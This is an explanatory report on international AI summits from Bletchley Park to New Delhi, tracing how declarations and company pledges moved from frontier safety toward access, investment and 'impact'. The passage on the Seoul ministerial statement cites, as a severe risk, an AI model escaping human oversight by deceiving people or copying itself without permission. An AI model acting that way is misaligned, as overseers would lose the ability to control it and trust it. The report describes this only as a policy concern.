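# From safety to action and impact: the Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 AI summits

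## What were the AI summits, and what had they agreed on safety before Paris?

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain and South Korea held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. A fifth will follow in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Company executives, researchers and civil society groups attend alongside ministers and heads of government. About 150 people came to Bletchley and roughly 600,000 to New Delhi, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

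The Bletchley and Seoul summits focused mainly on safety, in the fairly narrow sense of preventing severe harm from the most capable AI systems, whether through misuse or loss of control. Paris and New Delhi gave more attention to innovation, access and inclusion. No treaty fixes the agenda, so a host has a lot of freedom to change it. Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, argues that a summit's outcome depends largely on the host's commitment, resources and priorities.

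### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The definition is relative, so a model that qualified in 2023 can stop qualifying as more advanced models appear. A frontier developer is a company that builds such systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its home government is that of the country where it is headquartered.

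That last definition comes from a pledge that companies made in Seoul, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which is available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The definition has some odd effects. For example, Google DeepMind has its main offices in London, but its home government for this purpose is presumably the American one, because it belongs to Google and signed together with it.

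A middle power is a state with real diplomatic or economic weight that does not lead in frontier AI. France, India, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea all fit. Several of them have AI companies, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Naver in South Korea. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* still counted only two countries able to develop frontier models, the United States and China, and described the rest of the world as an "AI taker". The list of companies that signed the frontier model pledge in Seoul looks less lopsided, with nine from the United States, one from China and six from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. However, signing the pledge does not prove that a company can build a frontier model.

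### Declarations and pledges

A summit declaration is a political text that governments negotiate and endorse, but it creates no legal duties and no court can enforce it. EU officials handle these texts as "non-binding instruments". The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the process for Paris. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, brought drafts to the member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, took their comments, and submitted the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. The Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) confirms that the EU used the same category for New Delhi a year later. So officials may finish the wording before the leaders arrive, leaving open which countries will endorse it.

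Those names give a declaration most of its force. Other governments and campaigners can quote a sentence back at a state that endorsed it, and diplomats can use it as a starting point for the next text. States can also endorse a declaration late, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley text almost a year after the summit.

In a company pledge, companies make promises about their own conduct, whereas governments mostly use a declaration to set down a shared view and say what they will work towards. A company may promise to publish a particular document by a particular date, and anyone can check whether it did. The host governments help to arrange and announce such a pledge, but it is just as voluntary as a declaration. The UK government's announcement of the Seoul pledge, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes a comment from Yoshua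 Bengio, the computer scientist who leads an international report on AI safety. He said that the pledge marked an important step and that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The text, published in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is best known for warning that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments were concerned about deliberate misuse and about failures of control, where a system does something its makers did not intend. Cybersecurity and biotechnology worried them most. They only encouraged developers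 to be open, in a way that suited the context, about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. They set no date and did not specify who should get the information.

The declaration also contains a good deal about development, the digital divide and the value of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. These subjects were therefore part of the series before France and India hosted their summits, although the declaration focused mainly on frontier risk.

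The countries at Bletchley also backed an international scientific report on frontier AI, with Bengio leading the writing. On the second day a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, which did not include China or India, agreed a plan for testing new models with leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under the terms set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside experts test frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They also planned to share the results, when safe and appropriate, with other countries where a model would be used.

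Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing and research, at the same time, and companies at the summit agreed to work with it on tests before release. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), multiple participants suggested that the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis.

### Seoul, May 2024

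Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It produced two main government texts, both in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals, and supported cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU, now including India, Indonesia and Kenya, signed a longer statement that is much more specific than the Bletchley text about what a severe risk is. The ministers' examples were a model that could give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

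Fewer great powers backed this more precise agreement. China sent officials to Seoul, and they joined the talks on safety, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China as a signatory. The ministers also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. They did so "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the summit in France, which did not bind them to that deadline.

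Sixteen companies accepted something firmer when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes additions to the list as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives a total of 20 organisations. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess severe risks, which levels of risk it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them.

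Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits. In an interview, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), he described these promises as a good start but very general. A company could promise to test its models without settling which tests to run, how far outsiders would take part, or who would be told about a serious incident. The companies did set a clear deadline for publishing their frameworks, "by the upcoming AI Summit in France".

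### Why countries without frontier developers cared

Most of the governments at these meetings had no frontier AI developer at home, but their citizens would still live with the systems. If a model helps criminals break into hospital networks, a hospital in Nairobi is as exposed as one in San Francisco, wherever the company trained the model. Participants at Bletchley raised this about developing countries in particular, which may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects. The leaders in Seoul also recognised that the benefits and risks would reach all states.

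A government in this position can have its researchers probe models that are already on the market. It depends on the developer, or the developer's home government, for access to unreleased models and for information about the company's internal test results, near misses and reasons for deciding that a model was safe enough to sell. The home governments did not necessarily know much either. When Britain announced the Seoul pledge, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said it was clear that neither government leaders nor the public had the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models.

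The arrangements made before Paris favoured home governments, those of the countries where AI companies develop their models. Under the Bletchley testing plan, the home government takes the lead in ensuring that a model is tested, and shares the results with other countries if it judges that safe and appropriate. Countries where people use the model are still responsible for protecting their own citizens. In Seoul, companies promised to give "trusted actors" the more detailed information that they could not publish, but the only such actors they named were their home governments and bodies appointed for the purpose. For nine of the first 16 signatories, the home government was the United States. Indian or Kenyan officials could hope to see only what a company published and anything else that the company or the US government chose to share. Published safety frameworks therefore mattered a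 great deal to countries that would not receive the more detailed information.

Britain partly got round the problem through its AI Safety Institute, because companies agreed to let the institute test models from abroad. This arrangement depended on the companies' consent, and on specialists and money that many other countries at the summits probably could not match.

Safety information was probably not a priority for much of the rest of the world. Transformer reported before the New Delhi summit that catastrophic risk was not high on the agenda of most developing countries, which worried more about getting access to the technology. Middle powers also had commercial and political hopes. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people wanted the summit to help these countries shape the AI era, so that the benefits would not end up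 with a handful of American and Chinese companies.

It is also unclear what the leading states would gain from sharing. In the Transformer article, Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked why an AI superpower would discuss the national security side of AI with a country at the opposite end of AI development. She would prefer a small group of leading countries and companies to handle the safety of advanced AI, and a wider group to handle its public benefits. A small group might well agree on more, but everyone outside it would still depend on its members for information. Countries would still need that information even if they had access to AI, because a health ministry that wants to run its clinics on a foreign model has even more reason to ask how that model fails.

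The number of countries that signed a summit's main text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) and 90 in New Delhi (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The Indian ministry's list has 92 names because it also includes the EU and a United Nations fund for agriculture. Just after the New Delhi summit, Fortune counted 88 countries and organisations.

| Host | Date | Title | Main text | Company pledge |
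|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Bletchley Park) | November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU | No joint safety pledge; developers joined a testing plan |
| South Korea and Britain (Seoul) | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU; Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments: 16 companies, later 20 |
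| France (Paris) | February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Safety frameworks from the Seoul pledge due |
| India (New Delhi) | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the UN agriculture fund | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments: 13 companies, by the count of Singh and colleagues |

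## How did France change the agenda in Paris in February 2025?

France kept safety on the programme in Paris as one of five themes, but gave most of the attention to access, jobs, energy and investment. Anne Bouverot, an engineer and business leader with a doctorate in AI, ran the preparations as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. She explained the plan in a July 2024 podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024).

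### From "safety" to "action"

The interviewer, Tammy Haddad, asked why France was holding an "AI Action Summit" rather than a safety summit. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so holds people back. She also wanted to show, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She thought that Bletchley and Seoul had done a great job of bringing people together and agreeing voluntary commitments, but that at some point governments had to stop adding small promises and do something concrete.

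France would therefore not ask companies for new safety pledges. Bouverot wanted to review the existing ones and follow the work of the national institutes that test AI models. When Haddad objected that nobody checks voluntary commitments, Bouverot proposed technical standards and public reporting of how well each company meets them. She did not explain who would write the standards or what would make companies publish their results.

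She also thought the public should see test results, for example on privacy or on how well a model works in French or Spanish. She made an exception for national security tests, which each country would want to keep to itself. That exception probably covers much of what had worried governments at Bletchley and Seoul.

Bouverot doubted that a summit about frontier models, or about red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), would mean much to citizens around the world. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change. People she met from Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and parts of Europe kept telling her that they wanted to take part in AI, and she thought they needed computing power, data and practical training to do so. She also argued, in French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*, for doing everything possible to reduce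 AI's risks and to help it develop in a good direction.

### The five tracks

More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups joined working groups that met from the summer of 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the five tracks.

| Track | What the organisers wanted |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | A global platform for data, open models and other tools that any country can reuse |
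| Future of work | A network of observatories to follow AI's effects on jobs, and more dialogue with workers |
| Innovation and culture | Faster use of AI, respect for copyright and support for reliable news |
| Trust in AI | Open technical tools and common standards for safety and security |
| Global governance | Better coordination of existing initiatives, with more countries taking part |

The organisers placed safety in the "Trust in AI" track, alongside disinformation, ethics and discrimination. They planned to cover cybersecurity and the serious risks of malicious use, and repeated Bouverot's promise to take stock of companies' voluntary commitments. Their description of the track leaves out loss of control, which had been half of the Bletchley warning. They also scheduled a half-day exercise for 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity experts to work through simulated crises involving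 AI systems.

People who wanted to discuss loss of control mostly did so at side events. Laura Caroli, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted around 100 side events over about ten days. She wrote in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that while companies and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be having a separate and very lively summit.

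The French had a reasonable argument for a broad agenda. According to the press kit, only seven countries, France among them, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. A meeting about testing frontier models would have given most of those 119 governments little to do. However, the organisers could have added subjects for them without shrinking the part about severe risks, so the argument about inclusion doesn't explain why they shrank it.

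### India as co-chair

India sat on the steering committee and all five working groups, and co-led the governance group with France. Macron said that he and Prime Minister Narendra Modi had wanted to chair the summit together because they both believed in AI at the service of humanity. He also wanted to work with American companies, China and India "whatever the geopolitics will be".

The partnership suited the French argument about access. The organisers wanted emerging and developing countries to get AI services and skills while keeping their "strategic independence and sovereignty". France would have found that case harder to make alone, as a rich country with its own AI companies to promote.

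### The wish to draw investment

Macron was frank about the summit's commercial side. He closed the first day with a speech to an audience that included many investors (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron, 2025). He told them to choose France and Europe for AI, and added that "this is exactly what this summit is about". French and foreign private investors had promised €109 billion over the coming years. He said this matched the big recent announcements in the United States, relative to the size of the French market.

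Macron's main selling point was electricity. Nuclear plants produce more than three quarters of France's power, and the country had exported about 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so it could supply new data centres without taking power from homes and factories. His government had also found 35 sites for them. He adapted President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". He promised to simplify regulation and speed up permits the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with a fixed deadline and one person in charge.

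This fitted the environmental theme. The organisers had called AI's energy use untenable, citing forecasts that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. One solution they proposed was low-carbon power, which France had for sale.

The promised investment fitted less well with sovereignty. Macron had written in the press kit that the future of AI was a question of "sovereignty and strategic independence", and the organisers complained that a few private companies held too much of the market. But much of the money was foreign. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, intended to spend €20 billion, and financing from the United Arab Emirates might reach €50 billion, according to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*. Together, these could account for nearly two thirds of the total. French law gives the government some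 control over data centres in France, but the owners still decide a good deal about who uses them and on what terms.

Caroli noticed a change in how Macron described the European approach. Macron gave the protection of copyright, human creativity and children as examples. He did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness among them, although the European Commission had built its AI policy around these for years.

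### What governments agreed

The summit's main text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It has six numbered paragraphs, and a footnote limits it to civilian uses of AI. Other groups signed separate texts on particular subjects, including one on human control of weapons that use AI.

In paragraph 1, the governments present the summit as a way to serve the public interest and narrow digital divides, in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They name science, "solutions" and policy standards as guiding principles. By "solutions" they chiefly mean open AI models. In paragraph 2, they call for a more diverse AI ecosystem and for urgent help to developing countries that want to build their own abilities.

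Paragraph 3 is the longest. After acknowledging the work of the UN, the African Union, the G7 and several other bodies, the signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation, without too much of the market in a few hands;
- good effects on work and on sustainable growth;
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet;
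- international cooperation on governance.

Safety appears here as one of seven adjectives. The three measures that follow were at different stages. Governments had "launched" a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, "discussed" energy and recognised "the need" to know more about jobs.

The platform is meant to support public AI projects and reduce duplication between them by helping with data, computing power, training, audits and funding. A footnote lists nine founding members: Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

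On energy, the signatories welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency. According to Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), Fatih Birol, the agency's head, told the summit that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025 and collect global data on AI's electricity needs. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. Ten countries supported it, including Britain, which refused to sign the main statement.

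The plan for labour observatories is vaguer, and the statement contains no budget, date or list of members. Governments wanted a network of observatories to help anticipate how AI would affect workplaces, training and education. The French organisers intended to link existing public and private bodies, which is cheaper than setting up new ones. Bouverot had expected from the start that this area would mostly produce shared examples. She thought AI would change about 80 per cent of jobs without abolishing them, and pointed to Germany's tradition of talking to unions about such changes.

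In paragraph 4, governments reaffirm their promises to set up a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both under the United Nations. UN members had already adopted both ideas in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported working through the UN because it includes countries that have little AI of their own. In a speech, he warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

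Paragraph 6 lists upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, but not the next meeting in the AI summit series. People already expected India to host it, but some European officials told CSIS that, given the lack of tangible results, they might ask for the summits to end and put their effort into the UN and other existing bodies.

### Where safety survived

Most of the statement's text on safety is in paragraph 5. In it, the governments link the benefits of AI to progress on "Trust and Safety". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to "continue the work on AI transparency".

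Noting something in a diplomatic text means acknowledging it without necessarily approving of it. The governments could instead have welcomed the Seoul commitments or urged companies to fulfil them. They did not mention that the companies' safety frameworks were due by this summit, or report any result from the stocktaking France had planned.

The promise on transparency is just as weak. It does not specify who should disclose what, or to whom, so a government could honour it with almost any project described as promoting transparency. Governments asked developers for nothing in Paris, whereas at Bletchley they had at least encouraged openness.

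The statement does not contain the words "frontier", "catastrophic" or "severe", and it does not mention biological weapons, loss of control or the testing of models. "Risks" appears once, in reference to information integrity, which in practice mostly means disinformation. The only other use of "safety" is in paragraph 4, in a long list of questions for global reflection that ranges from sustainable development to intellectual property.

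Some signatories saw more continuity. The Australian Department of Industry said the statement builds on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The statement did leave the earlier promises in place, and a government could go on testing models as before. But it added nothing on severe risks, not even the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped for.

### What changed in the last days

A late draft does not support the idea that negotiators took the safety language out at the last minute. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a copy from 7 February, three days before the summit. Its paragraph 5 is the same as in the final version, and the word "frontier" is missing there too. If anyone removed stronger wording, they did so before that date.

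Macron's press service released the final text, Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February. It fills in the number of participating countries and adds footnotes, one of which lists the platform's founding members. The only change of substance is in paragraph 4. In the draft, governments claimed to "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums that examine the subject.

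*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Singh and Verdier) gives some background that may explain the edit. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry led the governance group, whose members included 29 states and seven technology companies. The group spent seven months mapping what AI governance should cover and where the gaps and overlaps were. Its members agreed on some broad headings, such as transparency, accountability and safety, but their talks on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together were inconclusive.

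The group then compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on what the organisations running them had declared. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those declarations. They left it with the group's members and UN officials for future use. Singh and Verdier do not discuss the wording of the summit statement, but governments might well have hesitated to claim credit for a map when part of the work behind it would remain unpublished.

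France wanted to fix a piecemeal system of governance in which, its organisers had said, companies face strict demands on paper but no institution can enforce them. Its working group had a milder version of the same problem, since it could collect accounts of what others were doing but could not check them.

### How many signed

Reports gave different totals for the signatories, mainly because countries were still joining. The list that the Élysée released on 11 February has 58 numbered country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the real number was 57. Another 15 names follow, including the UN, the OECD, the consumer organisation BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* referred to "60 signatories so far".

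Canada's copy of the list, which CNW (2025) sent out on 12 February, names Estonia only once and adds Cambodia. It has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and no longer includes the companies and campaign groups. ThePrint, an Indian news site, also reported 58 countries.

The best count of the declaration's final signatories is 63, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action reported that total on 13 February, when the count had risen from 58 the day before. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) also gave 61 countries a day later, but CSIS's figure of 61 includes regional blocs as well as countries. China and India signed, while the United States and Britain did not.

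### What became of the money

It is unclear how much of the €109 billion investors have spent. In a November 2025 report published on the government website Vie publique, France's Court of Auditors still described it as money announced for the coming years, mainly for data centres. Some spending does seem to be under way, as Brookfield was adding to its spending on French data centres in June 2026, according to *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* (Stanciuc, 2026).

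By then the headlines were about newer pledges. In June 2026, companies promised about €93 billion across 71 projects at Choose France, a yearly investment event at Versailles. The largest pledge came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, which planned to spend up to €75 billion on data centres with 5 gigawatts of total capacity. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) explains that only €45 billion of the €93 billion was a firm commitment, all of it from SoftBank. The rest consisted of conditional maximums and multi-year plans.

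*France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives a higher total for the same event, which is easy to confuse with the €109 billion of the year before. Officials and investors warned that limits on the electricity grid and slow permits could delay the projects. Macron had promised in Paris that France would be quick on both. A national electricity surplus is of little use to a data centre until it is connected to the grid.

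The public-interest money was much smaller from the start. On 11 February 2025 France and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation with $400 million from the French government, Google, Salesforce and several American charities. It appears to be the main practical result of the platform in the Paris statement. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists eight of the platform's nine founding members as partner countries, with Switzerland in place of India, the summit's co-chair.

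Current AI planned to work on data, open tools and accountability, including audits of AI systems. According to Fortune (2025), it hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that by July 2026 the foundation had commitments of just over $400 million, barely more than at its launch, and was still aiming for $2.5 billion. France had put in €100 million. The same article reported that the foundation made its first grants in June 2026. They totalled $3.2 million, less than one per cent of the money committed, and went to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon.

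The grants fund work such as datasets in more than 50 African languages, tools that keep Indigenous communities' data in their own territory, and ways to audit AI systems. In India, Current AI worked with the government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Ten organisations also helped Current AI build an open-source chatbot, Alpha Chat, in seven weeks. Ayah Bdeir, the foundation's chief executive, does not think it should measure itself by scale, which she regards as Big Tech's way of thinking. Her view is reasonable for a language project in the Amazon, but less so for a foundation that wants to give the whole world a public alternative to commercial AI.

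## How did India change the agenda again in New Delhi in February 2026?

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, moved the agenda further from safety when it hosted the next summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on getting AI to people who do not yet benefit from it. The Paris statement still had a paragraph about safety, but the New Delhi declaration has one about "secure" and "trusted" AI instead and never uses the word "safety".

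### The case for "impact"

India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and it based its case on their needs. According to Singh and colleagues, the earlier summits had dealt mostly with how to build and govern frontier models safely, while India focused on what AI could do for people once it was built. Countries in the Global South often share problems such as overstretched hospitals, uneven schooling and farms exposed to climate shocks, so a tool that works in one may well work in another. They also have reason to ask who controls the chips, data and models behind these tools.

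Just after the summit, Modi (2026), in *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI*, gave examples of AI helping Indian farmers. Sarlaben, an assistant from the dairy cooperative Amul, advises 3.6 million farmers, mostly women, in their own language on cattle health. Bharat VISTAAR gives farmers information about the weather and market prices. Modi argued that technology does the most good when people share it instead of guarding it as a strategic asset. He also had national ambitions, and ended by inviting the world to design and develop AI in India.

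Modi also presented a framework for governing AI called MANAV, which means "human". It is stricter than the declaration that governments endorsed, which includes none of MANAV's provisions for transparent rules, "robust oversight" and AI that people can verify.

The summit had three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or working groups. Other countries helped to run the groups; the Netherlands and Indonesia, for example, led the one on economic growth and social good, according to *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

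India's argument is good for most governments, which will use AI but never build a frontier model. But like France's argument for a broad agenda, it was not a reason for them to drop safety.

### A summit open to the public

India opened its summit to the public, unlike the closed meeting at Bletchley. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's IT ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank whose staff attended. They saw thousands of excited young engineers there and found the event more like a trade show than a policy conference.

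Attendance estimates vary widely. India Today NE's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives more than 250,000 visitors, Brookings gives 300,000, and Singh and colleagues give about 600,000. The highest figure may count entries over several days rather than people. Reports about the summit also mention the number 250,946, which is a count of pledges, not attendance. According to New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, that many people pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly, which set a Guinness World Record.

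### What the seven pillars created

The declaration has a short passage on each of seven pillars, which match the working groups. The governments mention at least one new platform, charter or set of principles in every passage.

| Pillar | What the summit created | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | 22 countries and organisations at launch, later 25 |
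| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | More than 80 case studies from over 30 countries at launch |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | 22 partner countries |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | 19 partner countries |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | 20 countries and UNICEF, if this is the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI |
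| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling, and a playbook on training workers | 23 countries for the principles |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | More than 20 countries for the principles |

All of these are voluntary, and the declaration provides no budget, deadline or permanent staff for any of them. The governments only "take note" of most of them, much as they noted the companies' promises in Paris. They go slightly further with the principles on efficient AI, which they recognise "would guide us".

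Far fewer countries joined each scheme than endorsed the declaration. The Charter, for instance, has the support of little more than a quarter of the endorsers. It promotes wider access to basic resources such as computing power, data and open models. In The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* (2026), experts including Kavita Bhatia of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, contrast this "democratic diffusion" with the concentration of resources. But the Charter is voluntary, so it does not entitle countries that are short of chips to any, and the companies that own most chips have not given up any of theirs.

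The Global AI Impact Commons is less ambitious than its name suggests. Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission, explained in The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons* that he meant a repository of examples of AI in use. Before the summit, the Financial Times had reported that India would seek international agreement on a "global AI commons", a term that could have meant shared models or computing power.

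Such a repository could still be useful. Many AI projects in poorer countries succeed in a trial but never grow. The Commons describes in a standard format what each project achieved and what money, technology and staff it needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether to copy it. Singh and colleagues mention Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now trying out. It transfers fairly well because it needs few resources and the countries share a common law tradition.

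The same paper argues that the Commons should also include failures, such as projects that harmed users or were abandoned. The Commons currently favors successful projects, which limits what a health ministry can learn from it about how AI goes wrong. It will also become an unreliable archive unless it has stable funding and someone to check and update the entries.

The Trusted AI Commons is closer to the concerns of Bletchley and Seoul. It is meant to collect technical tools, benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and good practices that anyone can adapt. This could help countries that cannot afford a testing institute like Britain's, but they would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

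The other four pillars produced mainly networks, principles and manuals. The science network is supposed to connect research institutions and pool their AI capabilities. The declaration does not name the platform for social empowerment, but it is probably the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which appears among the documents in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*.

By late 2026 there was little progress to report. The Impact Commons is online and usable, and the Charter has gained a few supporters. For most of the other initiatives, the public record still seems to consist of their founding documents. Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, had recommended that the summit's voluntary mechanisms also be accountable. The declaration has no provision for reporting on what the new platforms achieve.

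### The words that governments left out

The Paris and New Delhi texts are about equally long, at well under a thousand words each, so it is reasonable to compare their word counts. The counts below leave out titles, footnotes and lists of signatories.

| Word | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| voluntary | 1 | 10 |
| non-binding | 0 | 3 |
| adoption | 0 | 6 |
| safety | 4 | 0 |
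| safe | 2 | 0 |
| risks | 1 | 0 |
| transparency | 2 | 0 |
| human rights | 3 | 0 |
| governance | 5 | 0 |
| inclusive | 4 | 0 |
| sustainable | 6 | 0 |
| frontier | 0 | 0 |

Singh and colleagues made a similar count for all four summits and found 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in Paris and none in New Delhi. Their figure for Paris matches the table if they counted "safe" together with "safety". France had already dropped the word "frontier", so India was not responsible for that change.

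The absence of "inclusive" and "sustainable" is more surprising, because people and planet were two of India's three themes. Governments express some of the same meaning in other words, saying that AI can uplift "all sections of society" and that they want it to use less energy. But they use no equivalent for "risk", and the closest phrase is "potential security aspects".

People who described the declaration often added words that it had left out. Singh and colleagues write that it centres on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but only "voluntary" is in the text. Fortune listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), a summary of a leaked draft, uses the word "safe", which is not in the text either. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure,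 trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) more accurately reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

The Indian government did something similar in July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a UN meeting in Geneva that AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights and prevent misuse. He said the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles, IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reported. That may fairly describe some speeches there, including Modi's, but the declaration mentions none of the three principles.

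Critics saw the gap on human rights as serious. Amnesty International complained that the summit had not secured concrete commitments to stop destructive practices by governments and companies. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty's examples were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. These are uses of AI by states, and a declaration about wider adoption that does not mention rights offers little protection against them.

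In New Delhi, the governments also left out the earlier summits and the Seoul commitments, both of which they had mentioned in Paris. They had given the United Nations and its new AI panel a paragraph in Paris, but in New Delhi they referred to them only as part of "existing international and other initiatives".

### The paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI"

The only passage in the declaration that could cover safety is the three sentences on secure and trusted AI. In the first, governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They value security here because people will use AI more if they trust it, whereas at Bletchley they wanted to prevent catastrophic harm.

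The second sentence is the longest and the hardest to pin down. It begins by noting that a deeper understanding of the "potential security aspects" remains important. Governments then recognise the importance of four things:

- security in AI systems;
- "industry-led voluntary measures";
- the adoption of technical solutions;
- "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

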